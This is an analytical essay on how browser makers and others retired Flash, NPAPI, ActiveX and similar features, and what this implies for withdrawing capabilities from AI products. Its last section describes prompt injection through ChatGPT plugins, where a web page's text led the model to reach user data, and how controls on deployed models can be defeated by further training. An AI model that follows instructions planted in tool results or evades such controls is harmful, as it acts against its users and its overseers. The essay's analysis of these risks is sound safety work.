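HTML had become a better replacement for Flash by July 2017. Mozilla's *Firefox Roadmap for Flash End-of-Life* (2017) cites a report from Kongregate, a games site, that half of that year's game updates used HTML, up from none in 2010. This figure measures new work, so it is little evidence about older games whose makers had stopped updating them.

Because the replacements took years to arrive, users needed protection from Flash's flaws in the meantime. Google had shipped Flash as part of Chrome, so it had to rebuild the browser to deliver a fix. From October 2016, Chrome downloaded Flash separately, which let Google send out Adobe's monthly updates quickly without changing the rest of the browser. This took a good deal of engineering for a component Google wanted people to use less, but a long notice period leaves users exposed for longer, and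 fast patching is the main way to make that tolerable.

### Asking permission a little more often

LaForge's 2016 proposal relied on how websites detected Flash. Their scripts checked the browser's list of plugins, and Chrome would stop including Flash in that list. A site with an HTML5 version would then show it, and visitors would not notice the change. A site without one would usually try to run Flash anyway or send the visitor to Adobe's download page. Chrome would intercept either attempt and show a prompt where the user could choose whether to allow Flash on that site.

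This approach had an odd flaw. A site that tried to run Flash without checking for it would trigger the prompt and then work, but a more careful site that checked first and displayed a plain "You need Flash" message would stop working. The developer who noticed this expected the owners of such sites to learn quickly.

To avoid prompting people too often, LaForge first planned to exempt the ten sites that loaded Flash most often. These sites accounted for about 28% of all Flash loads, and YouTube alone for 8.26%. The list was unpopular. A developer of live video services complained that Google's own video company was getting special treatment, and another reader pointed out that criminals had recently spread malicious adverts through Yahoo, which was also on the list.

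In September 2016, LaForge (2016) announced in *(Update) Intent to Implement* that Google was dropping the list. Chrome already gave each site a person visited a score from 0 to 100, based on how often they came back and how long they stayed. It would now use that score instead, asking about Flash only on sites below a threshold that would rise month by month.

The score a site needed to run Flash without Chrome asking the user first was 1 in January 2017 and doubled each month to reach 32 in June. Google held it there over the summer, then raised it to 64 in September and 100 in October. If someone played on the same Flash games site most evenings and this gave the site a score of 60, Chrome would not ask before running Flash there until September. On a site they had never visited, Chrome would ask as soon as the feature reached them.

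This gave users most of the protection early while delaying most of the inconvenience. People lured to an unfamiliar page by an attacker saw the new question immediately, while their favourite sites worked as before. At first, it did nothing about malicious adverts on sites that people visited every day. Clearing the browsing history also erased the score, so some users saw the questions much sooner than Google intended.

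Google tested each stage on some users before others. In *Roll-out plan for HTML5 by Default*, Deily (2016) planned to start with 1% of people on the ordinary version of Chrome and half of those on the next test version, then include everyone else in February 2017. As Google raised the threshold, it at one point set it to 8 for one user in eight and kept it at 4 for the rest, to measure the effect of the next step.

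The test versions also used a threshold of 30 well before the public launch to expose problems early, and it did. In October 2016 a tester found that the game FarmVille 2 showed only a white screen, with no prompt about Flash. An employee of a large gaming corporation reported that he had clicked "Allow" and nothing had happened. LaForge asked them for examples. He had originally aimed to reach a threshold of 100 by the middle of 2017, but the final schedule gave sites until October.

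Someone who still played a Flash game in Chrome would have seen roughly the following sequence. The dates from 2018 to 2020 are the roadmap's targets.

| Date | What Chrome changed | What the player noticed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Paused small Flash content from other sites | Some adverts stopped moving |
| January to October 2017 | Asked about Flash on more and more sites | One question per site |
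| September 2018 | Forgot each permission when the browser closed | The same question after every restart |
| July 2019 | Switched Flash off by default | A trip to the settings page before the question would even appear |
| May 2020 | Added the end date to the question | A warning |
| January 2021 | Removed Flash | The game no longer loaded |

The share of daily desktop users who visited any site with Flash, whether or not they needed it, fell from 80% to 17%, partly during this programme. Much of the Flash that disappeared was advertising or hidden objects, and Chrome was by then reporting to many sites that it had no Flash. The figure therefore shows how rarely people still encountered Flash but is a poor measure of how many would miss it.

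Google also sold advertising, which gave it a way to move sites off Flash that no other browser maker had. In 2016 it announced that it would ban Flash adverts. According to the magazine Prospect, these then made up 84% of online banner adverts. The ban took effect about six months before Adobe's announcement of July 2017. LaForge had explained that many sites with a working HTML5 version kept using Flash because of the adverts they carried, and the ban removed that reason.

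### Why the browser makers needed a shared date

If Google had removed Flash from Chrome in 2017 and no other browser maker had followed, players whose games stopped working would have opened them in another browser, and the games' makers would have told them to. Google would have lost users without stopping them from running Flash, and the makers would have had little reason to rewrite their games.

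Browser makers had reason to worry that restricting Flash alone would lose them users. In 2016, when LaForge was proposing only an extra click to run Flash, one Flash developer urged others to tell their users that Chrome was no longer the recommended browser. He argued that Google would change its mind once Chrome's market share dropped. If browsers all remove Flash on the same date, developers have no other browser to recommend.

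Developers also wanted a date. In May 2016 the games developer who expected to spend a year on rewriting asked whether Google meant to remove Flash eventually, so that he could plan ahead. Another game developer, who accepted that Flash was on its way out, asked Google either to keep allowing it for as long as Adobe would patch it or to remove it completely, because exceptions and half-measures left companies unsure what to expect. LaForge replied that Google had no plans to announce about ending Flash, and that any future plans would depend on usage and what was best for users.

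The developers got a date 14 months later, on 25 July 2017, when Adobe announced in *Flash & the Future of Interactive Content* that it would stop updating and distributing Flash at the end of 2020. Adobe named Apple, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla as partners in the decision, and the browser makers published matching plans the same day. Facebook mattered because it had become the last major site for Flash, with some 650 million people playing Flash games there, according to Quartz.

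The notice period was almost three and a half years, more than three times what the games developer thought he needed in the best case. It was also long enough for some older commitments to expire. One developer had told LaForge about lessons for Greek high schools, built in Flash with European Union money around 2009, that were supposed to keep working for ten years.

An agreement like this can still fail, because the last browser to run Flash would attract users from browsers that had dropped it. Adobe made holding out much less tempting by ending its patches, since any browser that still ran Flash would then be running a plugin with new flaws that nobody would fix. Mozilla gave this as its reason for promising that no version of Firefox would load Flash after Adobe's support ended. The arrangement worked because a single company made Flash and was willing to stop. No single company could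 do the same for NPAPI, since many companies made plugins for it.

The companies agreed on the end date but phased Flash out differently. Apple was already the strictest. WebKit's *Adobe Announces Flash Distribution and Updates to End* explains that Apple's phones and tablets had never run Flash, its Macs had come without it since 2010, and Safari kept it off until the user approved each site. Mozilla planned to switch Flash off by default in 2019 and then keep it only in the slow-changing edition of Firefox that many organisations use. Ordinary Firefox instead kept Flash until January 2021.

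Microsoft's intermediate steps changed too. Its 2017 plan included a stage in which Flash was off unless the user turned it back on, as Neowin reported at the time. In 2019 Microsoft decided not to change Internet Explorer 11 or the older version of Edge for the rest of that year, according to Neowin's *Microsoft will remove Flash from all of its browsers by December 2020*. Microsoft (2019) explained that it was rebuilding Edge on Google's Chromium code and that the new version would follow Chromium's timetable. Microsoft kept the final date and confirmed it again in September 2020.

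It probably helped that companies that weren't ready could pay for more time, so nobody had to move the date for everyone else. Adobe licensed HARMAN, a long-standing partner, to sell them support, updates and help rewriting their Flash content after 2020. Google suggested combining HARMAN's support with a Chrome feature that opens chosen sites in an older browser.

### The last weeks

Adobe had one more problem. Flash was on a great many computers, and ending support would not remove it from any of them. If Adobe wanted to disable those copies in 2021, it had to put the means into an update while it was still sending updates out. The last steps went as follows:

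1. After May 2020 every new version of Flash contained what Axway's *FLASH EOL*, a support page from a business software company, calls a "timebomb". It would stop Flash from playing anything from 12 January 2021.
2. In August 2020 Chrome was due to stop accepting blanket permissions from companies. Administrators had to find out which of their sites still used Flash and list each one.
3. In October 2020 Adobe began to prompt people to uninstall Flash.
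4. On 31 December 2020 Adobe's support ended.
5. On 12 January 2021 the block took effect. Anyone who opened a Flash game saw a small banner that led to an explanation on Adobe's website, as MacRumors' *Adobe Flash is Officially Dead After 25 Years* (2021) described.
6. By 21 January Google had released Chrome 88, which had no Flash in it, as Tyson (2021), in *Google Chrome 88 removes Flash and FTP support*, reported. Google also planned for older versions of Chrome to treat Flash as out of date and refuse to load it.

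The built-in block worked only in copies of Flash that had been updated in the second half of 2020, so it missed copies that nobody had updated since the spring. Those older copies had more known flaws, and only the browser makers could block them, by refusing to load any version of Flash.

Some companies could still get round the block. Adobe let administrators list the addresses where Flash should keep working, though it strongly discouraged this and would not support it, and the list worked only in browsers that still included Flash. Google left a setting in older versions of Chrome that let companies run Flash, and planned to end this option on most systems in September 2021. In mainland China, a separate company became Adobe's official distributor, according to Adobe's *Update on Flash Player EOL*. After more than three years' notice, Flash was therefore gone for ordinary users in most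 countries but still available, with restrictions, to some others.

### Was Flash dying anyway?

Many people think Apple killed Flash by keeping it off the iPhone. In a 2010 open letter, Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, said Apple refused to allow Flash because of its poor performance, poor security and lack of support for touch. Website owners who wanted to reach iPhone users had to build something that worked without Flash.

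Gruber (2017), who writes about Apple, thinks this ended Flash several years sooner, but that phones would have ended it anyway. Android phones ran Flash for a time, with bad results. According to one account quoted in Slashdot's *What Killed Adobe Flash?*, pages stuttered and playing video through Flash halved battery life.

Others put more weight on Adobe. The same Slashdot discussion quotes someone who had worked on Flash and believed the final decision was Adobe's own, with little influence from Jobs's letter. Adobe's actions fit this account fairly well. It stopped developing Flash for Android in 2011, which Gruber calls the strategic death of Flash. At the end of 2015, it announced that its Flash authoring program would become Animate and advised people to build with newer web standards. Quartz reported that by then over a third of what people made with the program already used HTML5.

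Both explanations account for a lot of the decline. W3Techs, a company that surveys the technology behind websites, found Flash on 28.5% of sites in early 2011 and on 2.2% in January 2021, according to iGuRu (2021). The first figure predates Chrome's pressure on Flash by years, but with only two figures we can't tell how much of the decline came before that pressure began. LaForge's reasoning supports the iPhone explanation, since Google acted in 2016 largely because so many sites had already built versions without Flash to work on phones.

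Phones did not push every site off Flash. A desktop game or a school's lessons could keep using it as long as desktop browsers ran it, and in 2016 some developers were still content to do so. One told LaForge that his company did not want to switch. Others said they would gladly switch once something else could do the job, but they thought nothing yet could. Phones gave them little reason to hurry, because Adobe had a tool for turning Flash games into phone apps. A fixed date for ending Flash support in every browser gave them a reason, and I would be surprised if the decline in Flash's use alone had removed these sites by 2021.

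## Did removing plugins and similar features make people safer?

Removing Flash closed a route of attack that criminals had used for years. It is hard to say how many people this protected, because browsers phased Flash out gradually while police, criminals and other software companies were also changing what they did. Two smaller restrictions by Microsoft have clearer before-and-after figures. South Korea, where banks had made customers install ActiveX controls, shows what can happen when a plugin disappears but the demand for it remains.

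### Exploit kits after Flash

Most criminals who attacked Flash rented an exploit kit, a ready-made package of attacks on browsers and plugins, rather than finding the flaws themselves. A hostile page, often reached through an advert, checked which software each visitor had and picked a flaw to match. Recorded Future, a company that tracks criminal activity online, found that eight of the ten flaws that exploit kits used most in 2015 were in Flash.

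Exploit kit activity fell most steeply in the spring of 2016. Proofpoint, an email security company, saw exploit kit traffic drop by 96% between April and mid-June, as two leading kits, Angler and Nuclear, became inactive. Russian police had just arrested about 50 people linked to the Lurk gang, and the security company Kaspersky later reported that the gang ran Angler. Chrome didn't start asking ordinary users for permission to run Flash on most sites until months later, so that change can't explain the drop.

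Flash's decline may help explain why exploit kits never recovered. Russian police arrested the author of Blackhole, then the leading kit, in 2013, and rivals soon replaced it. But no kit of the same size replaced Angler. Recorded Future counted 26 new kits in 2016, 10 in 2017 and 5 in 2018. By then only one of the ten flaws on its annual list was in Flash, and eight were in Microsoft products.

There are other explanations for that, though. Browsers had started to update themselves and to run pages in stronger sandboxes, fewer people used Internet Explorer, and criminals could send ransomware by email without exploiting a browser flaw. Kaspersky reported that Microsoft Office's share of the exploits it detected rose from 16% in late 2016 to 70% in late 2018. This looks like attackers switching to Office, but its share would also have reached 70% if attacks on Office had stayed level and all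 others had fallen by about 92%.

### AutoRun and Office macros

AutoRun was a Windows feature that started a program specified on a disc or USB stick when someone inserted it. This made it easy to install software from a CD, but it also helped spread worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. A worm could copy itself onto every USB stick plugged into an infected computer, then run on the next computer where someone used the stick.

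Windows 7 came out in 2009 with AutoRun switched off for USB sticks, and in February 2011 Microsoft began offering the same change to Windows XP and Vista users. AutoRun still worked for discs, and anyone could still open a USB stick and start a program by hand. For the kinds of malware that used AutoRun, Microsoft's malware removal tool was finding 59% fewer infections per scanned computer on XP by May than in 2010, and 74% fewer on Vista.

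A fall this large within a few months is hard to explain without the update, although there was no comparison group. The removal tool was also cleaning up infected computers, but it had been doing that since 2005. Some of the worms could also spread over networks, and the tool counted them however they had arrived, so the count would have stayed up if they had simply switched routes. The count would not have shown other criminals turning to different malware.

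The restriction on Office macros had a more mixed result. A macro is a small program inside a document that can, for example, fill in an accountant's monthly report. Office had long asked users before running one, so criminals wrote documents that urged readers to click the button allowing it. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that five Office programs would stop offering that button on files from the internet. Microsoft introduced the change in test versions in April, paused it in July after customers complained, and resumed it later that month. Companies can still allow macros from places they trust.

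In July 2022, Proofpoint reported that the number of email campaigns using macros fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, the number using Windows shortcuts and container files such as ISO and RAR, which hold other files, rose by nearly 175%.

We can't tell from those two percentages whether there were fewer attacks overall. If 300 campaigns a month had originally used macros and 60 the other file types, the total would have fallen from 360 to 267. If each group had started at 100, the total would have risen from 200 to 309. Also, Proofpoint counted campaigns, and one campaign may infect thousands of people or nobody.

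The timing of the fall is also odd, because most Office users didn't yet have the new block in June 2022. Microsoft had switched off an older kind of Excel macro by default that January, which probably accounts for part of the fall. Attackers may also have moved away from macros because of the announcement, much as many plugin makers and site owners left NPAPI before Google's deadline. The next winter they tried OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint found six campaigns using OneNote files in December 2022 and more than 50 in January 2023. Microsoft restricted attachments in OneNote too a few months later.

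I think the main difference between the two cases is whether the attack could change. A worm already in circulation can use only the routes its author gave it, so closing one slows it permanently, and each computer that escapes infection can't infect others. A gang that sends out new emails each week can switch to another kind of attachment. Exploit kits were closer to the second case because criminals rented them and could rent something else, so we should expect that many attacks moved to other methods after Flash was retired, though nobody has measured this well.

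### South Korea's banks and ActiveX

Some attackers kept targeting people who still used older software. In late 2017, attackers were using Magnitude, one of the surviving exploit kits, to deliver ransomware through flaws in Internet Explorer to South Koreans who still had that browser.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, so browsers sold abroad used keys of only 40 or 56 bits, which were short enough to guess. A South Korean agency developed its own encryption method, SEED, with 128-bit keys, and in 1999 the government launched a system of nationally issued digital certificates that served as customers' electronic signatures for online banking. No browser supported SEED or could manage these certificates, so banks supplied plugins to do both. The banks built the plugins with ActiveX because most people already used Internet Explorer.

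The rules expanded after 2005, when a thief used a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, to steal a customer's certificate password and take money from a bank account. In 2006 the regulator required banks to have customers install security programs, including protection against keyloggers. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) lists four programs that a customer had to install before banking: an encryption program, an antivirus program, a firewall and a program that scrambled keystrokes on their way to the browser. People using a Mac, Firefox or Chrome could not bank online.

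Kim and colleagues doubted that this made customers safer than customers of British or American banks, which asked for much less. In a government survey of 849 people, 98% kept their certificate's secret key on a hard disk or a removable drive, where only a password protected it. Two hackers had already stolen 450 million won, then about $386,000, from 86 accounts by recording passwords. The programs could clearly fail, but we can't tell from this case how many thefts they prevented.

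The researchers also surveyed 401 volunteers, 80 of whom had used both Korean and foreign online banks. Of these, 70% preferred the foreign banks, mostly because they were simpler or followed web standards. Of the 24 who preferred the Korean banks, 14 said they felt more secure. The volunteers were interested in the subject, so the percentages may not hold for all bank customers. Still, some customers took the extra programs as a sign of safety, which makes it harder for a bank to drop the programs.

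#### What replaced ActiveX

In 2015, the government dropped the legal duty to use the certificates and install the programs, partly because foreigners couldn't get a certificate, and Microsoft released Edge without ActiveX. Banks could have moved to the encryption and login methods that browsers offered by then, but nearly all financial companies kept requiring security programs under their own policies. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), a USENIX Security study, suggests this was because switching was too costly and difficult.

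The makers of the security programs rebuilt them as ordinary Windows software. A customer who visits a bank's website now goes through these steps:

1. A script on the bank's page tries to contact the security program on the customer's computer.
2. If there is no reply, the site sends the customer to a page with programs to install.
3. Once installed, the program starts whenever the computer does, and waits in the background for requests.
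4. On the next visit, the bank's page sends it requests, for example to read the certificate file. The program carries them out with access that the browser would never give a web page.

After browser makers stopped websites from running native components inside the browser, the banks' websites still controlled native programs outside it. In one respect this is worse than a plugin, because a browser maker can block a dangerous plugin, as Mozilla did with Flash in 2015, but doesn't control separate programs on the same computer. Since version 142, released in late 2025, Chrome has asked users for permission before a public website can contact programs on their machine, but customers will probably click "Allow" if their bank tells them to.

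#### What the researchers found

Yun and colleagues examined seven of the required programs and found 19 flaws. They read the scripts that banks' pages used, reverse-engineered the programs, and fed some of them malformed data to see what would crash. Several flaws came from the programs' design and would have been dangerous even in carefully written code. Browsers treat every page as a possible attacker, but these programs tended to trust any page that contacted them.

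For example, two programs were meant to protect passwords by encrypting each keystroke before other software could read it. The researchers found that a malicious website could use these programs to collect what the user typed. Other flaws let an attacker run code on the user's computer or see the name on their certificate.

The programs were also outdated. *South Korea's online security dead end* (Palant, 2023), which reviewed the same kind of software, found that developers were building it with Microsoft tools from about 15 years earlier and often left even those tools' basic protections switched off. One program contained an open-source library more than ten years old, although its maintainers had published over 50 newer versions.

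Patching was slow because each bank distributed the program itself, and its web pages relied on the details of how the program behaved. A fix could mean changing the program and every bank's website together. Flash did not have this problem, since Adobe could send one update to everybody. Banks were reluctant to change systems that worked, so they ended up offering very different versions. Yun and colleagues found one insurance company distributing a February 2019 version of a keystroke program, while a public service offered one from August 2023.

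One maker responded to a reported flaw by blocking the address that the researchers had used in their demonstration, but an attacker using a different address could still have exploited it. The maker fixed the flaw properly after a second report. The makers have now patched all the flaws, though in some cases they first limited which sites could contact the program because a full repair would take longer.

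#### The people who had to install them

Yun and colleagues surveyed 400 people, chosen to match the country's internet users by age and sex. Of those who banked online, 97% had installed at least one of the programs, and the rest weren't sure. But 59% of all respondents didn't understand what the programs did, and only 15% knew that the programs ran all the time. Just over half said they wouldn't have used them if given a choice.

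The researchers then checked the computers of 48 other volunteers and found an average of nine such programs on each, with 24 on one machine. Of the 48 volunteers, 27 had versions from 2022 or earlier. Most were in their twenties and came through a university's noticeboard and social networks, so the group was not typical. The results may understate the problem, because people like this probably look after their computers better than most.

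Attackers had noticed the programs before the academics did. SC Media's *Websites requiring security software downloads opened door to supply chain attack* reports that researchers at the security company ESET accused the North Korean group Lazarus of breaking into South Korean websites that asked visitors to install security software, and using those sites to deliver malware. In 2023 South Korea's intelligence service found North Korean hackers exploiting a certificate program. Yun and colleagues write that the attacks that year compromised 61 institutions and more than 10 million computers, but the second figure seems too high. Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking* (2023) gives 10 million as the intelligence service's estimate of how many computers had the program, not how many were attacked.

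Either way, the program was of no use to most of those people on days they weren't banking, and many didn't know it was there. In 2023 the authorities went further than asking people to update, and worked with antivirus companies to remove another exploited program from users' computers. Withdrawing it this way was necessary because installed copies stay on customers' computers even after a bank stops requiring the program.

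According to *Bank Security Programs Are a Route for Hackers* (Im, 2026, iNews24), a lawmaker presented figures in parliament in October 2026 showing that nine of the country's 19 banks still required customers to install separate security programs. He also reported 22 flaws in seven servers connected with one such program at a bank that hackers had recently attacked, though nobody had established that those flaws led to the data theft. The head of the financial regulator promised to discuss improvements with other agencies.

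Since the end of ActiveX, South Koreans can use any major browser, with its automatic updates and sandbox, which makes ordinary browsing safer. We can't tell whether banking is safer, because nobody tested the ActiveX versions of the security programs the way the current ones were tested. But removing the plugin did not remove the capability that made it dangerous, because the banks still wanted web pages to control software on the customer's computer. In KAIST's summary of the study, *In South Korea, mandatory financial security software becomes a backdoor*, the researchers call for web standards to replace the programs altogether. Kim and colleagues recommended much the same in 2011, when the law was still an obstacle.

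### Keeping Flash, or keeping what was made with it

Other organizations that depended on plugins kept using them in more limited ways. When Flash stopped working in January 2021, the South African Revenue Service still had tax forms that needed it. Later that month it released its own Windows browser, which ran Flash but opened only the tax authority's website. This was safer than telling taxpayers to keep an old browser for everything, because an attacker's page could not reach the plugin, though people mocked it at the time. The browser excluded anyone without Windows, and it gave more time to an agency that had already had more than three years' notice.

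A railway depot in Dalian, in north-eastern China, lost some of its work systems on the day Adobe's block took effect. Staff got them running again by installing an older copy of Flash without the block, but this meant giving up security updates. Chinese users could also get a supported version from Adobe's local distributor, but in February 2021 the security company Minerva Labs reported that this version came with a background program that opened windows full of adverts.

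Companies elsewhere that couldn't afford HARMAN's paid support had to rewrite their Flash software, stop using it, or run it on unpatched copies of Flash. Adobe could stop distributing Flash but couldn't take back the copies people already had. Similarly, a developer that lets anyone download an AI model's files can stop distributing them but can't take back the copies already downloaded.

Volunteers built a safer way to run old Flash games and cartoons. Ruffle is an emulator, a program that imitates Flash well enough to run files made for it. Its developers wrote it in Rust, so it avoids most of the memory errors that made Flash dangerous, and it runs inside the browser's sandbox. A website can add Ruffle to a page without changing its Flash files, so an animation can play even if its author no longer maintains it. The Internet Archive began using Ruffle for its Flash collection in November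 2020. Ruffle has handled older Flash files better than those written in Flash's later programming language, so some complex games did not work.

Since Flashpoint began in 2018, its volunteers have copied well over 100,000 games and animations from websites before they disappeared. People download the collection and play it outside the browser, often with the original player. Flash's flaws remain, but opening a known game from an archive is much less risky than letting a browser run Flash from any page.

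Both projects separated what people wanted to keep from the dangerous part. They could do this because a Flash game is a file that people can copy. This approach helped much less when a company's Flash pages were connected to a working stock system, because that system had to keep running with new data.

### Websites that go on calling a retired feature

Some websites keep using a feature after its maker announces its retirement, even though nobody decided to keep it. Google's Privacy Sandbox is an unusually well-measured example. It was a set of browser functions, begun in 2019 and meant to let advertisers work without third-party cookies, the small files that let a company recognise the same person on many sites. *Longitudinal Adoption and Deprecation of the Privacy Sandbox Web APIs* (Beugin, Barford and McDaniel, 2026) shows that adoption of these functions levelled off at about the time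 Google postponed and then dropped its plan to remove those cookies. In October 2025 Google announced the end of most of the functions, though not for security reasons.

The figures therefore show how websites respond to a retirement notice but don't measure attacks. Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, sent an automated browser to the 10,000 most popular websites every week. The browser accepted the cookie notice where it could find one, on about 3,200 to 3,800 sites, and recorded each call to one of the functions.

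| Retired function | What it was for | Sites calling it, June 2025 | Sites calling it, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Storage | Keeping data that several sites could use | About 20% | Near zero |
| Protected Audience | Showing adverts for things a person had looked at before | About 8% | Near zero |
| Topics and Attribution Reporting | Choosing adverts by interest; measuring whether they led to sales | 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points higher than in January | 19% to 27% |

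The last row is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives January figures of about 17% for Topics and 21% for Attribution Reporting. By either set of figures, at least one site in six was still calling each of them nearly three months after the announcement. Google had not yet removed the functions, and the researchers used an older version of Chrome with all of them switched on, so a recorded call only means that the site's code still tried to use the function. Further measurements up to 13 July 2026, shortly before the planned removal, showed little change.

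Calls to Protected Audience had almost stopped by early August 2025, well before Google's announcement, mostly because one advertising company quit using it. Calls to Shared Storage held steady until late November, then fell from about 19% of sites to almost none when Google's advertising service, DoubleClick, stopped making them. The advertising companies made these changes in scripts that thousands of website owners had put on their pages, so the owners did not each decide to stop.

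Anyone planning a withdrawal may need to persuade only a few dozen people, even when thousands of sites are affected. In January 2026, Grib and colleagues found only 41 outside companies still calling any of the Privacy Sandbox functions. With Flash, by contrast, each game's maker had to rewrite it. Sites may also need a feature less than a high count suggests, as with the old constants that Chrome deleted without complaint.

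Beugin and colleagues also found a case where closing one tracking route led companies to another that Google had built. Browsers used to send every website a detailed description of the user's browser and device, which trackers could combine with other details to recognise someone without cookies. Chrome shortened this description but added a function called User-Agent Client Hints that lets sites request the missing details. Google considered limiting how much each site could learn but dropped the idea, so Chrome grants every request. By early 2026 the function was used on 62% of page loads. Some of this use is for detecting bots and spam, but the most widespread scripts come largely from the tracking and advertising services of Google, Meta and Microsoft.

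### Harm removed, displaced and concentrated

When attacks through a closed route fall, some may have stopped and others may now come another way. Meanwhile, people who still have the old feature may be in more danger than before.

Suppose a million people have a plugin, and attackers infect 10,000 of them through it each year. The browser makers withdraw it, but 50,000 people keep an old copy because a system at work needs it. The plugin no longer gets patches, and attackers infect 1,500 of these people through it the next year. Some of the attackers switch to email and infect another 4,000 of the original million who would otherwise have been safe.

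| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Infections through the plugin | 10,000 | 1,500 |
| Extra infections through email | 0 | 4,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 5,500 |
| Yearly risk from the plugin for someone who has it | 1 in 100 | 3 in 100 |

The plugin's maker, looking only at its own product, would see an 85% fall in infections. The real improvement is 45%, because 4,500 infections have been prevented and 4,000 now happen through email instead. The remaining 1,500 are all among the one person in 20 who kept the plugin, and each of these people is now three times as likely as before to be infected through it. Withdrawing the plugin was still worthwhile on these numbers, but the people who kept it are worse off, and many of them had no say in what their employer or bank required.

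Disabling AutoRun for USB sticks comes closest to removing the harm, since the worms could not adapt and almost nobody needed the feature there. Restricting Office macros plainly displaced harm, and we don't know how much it reduced harm overall. South Korea had some of both of the other results. Customers moved from ActiveX to programs with similar dangers, and hackers who wanted to reach South Koreans in particular could target software that hardly anyone else in the world had installed.

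Vendors can reduce displacement by watching the likely alternatives before they close a feature, as Microsoft might have done with OneNote. Concentrated harm needs different help, because the people affected usually know the old feature is risky but can't stop using it. The South African tax browser limited what an attacker could reach, and Ruffle gave websites a safer way to run the same files. Paid support protects only the customers who can afford it, and the rest are the most likely to keep using unpatched copies.

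## What can be withdrawn from an AI product, and is the capability then gone?

After Google deleted NPAPI from Chrome, no website could load an NPAPI plugin in the new version. It is harder to remove a capability so completely from an AI product. Suppose a company sells a chatbot that can read its customers' email, and strangers learn to misuse it. The company can disconnect the email service, remove the feature for some customers, block certain requests, return to an earlier version of the model, retrain the model or shut it down. The email connection is ordinary code, which the company can delete much as Google deleted NPAPI. But the chatbot learned to write convincing letters through training, so that skill has no separate piece of code the company could delete.

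### Five ways to pull back

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) contains what seems to be the first systematic list of steps a developer can take when a model proves dangerous after release. The middle column gives some of the paper's examples, and the last column adds the closest step from the browser removals.

| Kind of correction | What the developer might do | Closest step in the browser removals |
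|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban some customers, or keep access only for approved ones | The override that let companies keep NPAPI |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | None |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs, or stop customers from training the model further | Pausing small Flash content from other sites |
| Restrict uses | Forbid high-stakes uses, or stop the model from browsing the web | Running Flash only on approved sites |
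| Shut down | Take the model off the market, power it off or destroy it | Deleting NPAPI |

Shutdown is the only correction that always takes the capability away from everyone. The others usually leave someone with it, although a developer that turns off a model's browsing for every customer has withdrawn that capability.

Limits on how often a capability can be used have no counterpart in the retirement of browser plugins, because a single visit to a hostile page was enough to infect a computer. With AI, harm often grows with the number of requests. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit. Users then build agents, which are programs that let the model work through many steps on its own, and some of these are found to be helping destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency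 services, then lifts it again several months later, after identifying the attackers.

These corrections work only if customers reach the model through servers the developer controls. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can enforce most of the restrictions on them.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) sorts twenty controls on models in use into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that fifteen already rest on technology in commercial use. Ansari also considers who might try to defeat each control: the developer, the company running the model, a user, or someone who trains the model further. The controls hold up reasonably well against users of low to medium skill when the company running the model cooperates. Further training removes enforcement controls built into the model, but those on the surrounding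 platform can survive it. None of the twenty is adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are mostly one person's, though a second rater checked seven of the twenty controls and agreed exactly on five.

### Tools, the closest match to plugins

A tool that links a model to an outside account, such as an inbox, is often called a connector. ChatGPT's first tools for outside services were even called plugins, and they worked like this:

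1. A developer described the service in a short file, including what it could do and how to call it.
2. When a user switched the plugin on, ChatGPT added this description to the text that the model read.
3. If the user's request seemed to need the service, the model wrote a call to it.
4. The service did the work, using the user's account if the user had connected one, and returned text.
5. The model read that text along with the rest of the conversation and carried on.

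The danger is in the last step, when the model reads the returned text, just as it was when a browser plugin decoded a stranger's file. The text might come from a web page or email that an attacker wrote, and it can contain instructions that the model follows as if the user had given them, which is called prompt injection. Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, reported an early demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, in which a web page used ChatGPT's plugins to get at the user's private data.

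Like a browser plugin, a tool acts with the user's authority on material from strangers, and is code that the vendor can delete. But tools are harder to patch. A programmer can fix a plugin that doesn't check the length of a file by adding the check, whereas a model that follows the wrong text has no faulty line to correct, because its makers trained it to follow instructions in text. That strengthens the case for removing a risky tool, or at least for limiting what it can reach.

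#### How ChatGPT's plugins opened and closed

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) announced plugins from Expedia, Instacart, Slack and nine other partners on 23 March 2023. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, get round safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI therefore limited the two plugins it ran itself. Its web browser could fetch pages but not submit forms, and its tool for running programs worked in a sandbox with no internet access. Google had contained Flash in a similar way with Pepper.

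Plugins from other companies were more varied. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) describes installing plugins that looked suspicious and finding numerous examples of potential security, privacy or safety risks, though it notes that bugs or poor practice could explain many of these without any malice. *Exploring ChatGPT App Ecosystem* (2024) examined 1,038 plugins and found that 173, or one in six, had faulty access controls and 368 could leak their developers' credentials, such as keys for other services.

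OpenAI removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen in November 2023, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins*. On 19 March 2024, it stopped users from installing plugins or starting conversations with them but let existing conversations continue until 9 April, according to a notice on OpenAI's forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*.

OpenAI seems to have retired ChatGPT plugins because of low demand rather than security. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. The plugin store had a little over 1,000 plugins when OpenAI closed it, while the store for custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular jobs) had hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would probably have dropped plugins even if they had been perfectly safe, so their retirement tells us little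 about how a company withdraws a tool because of risk.

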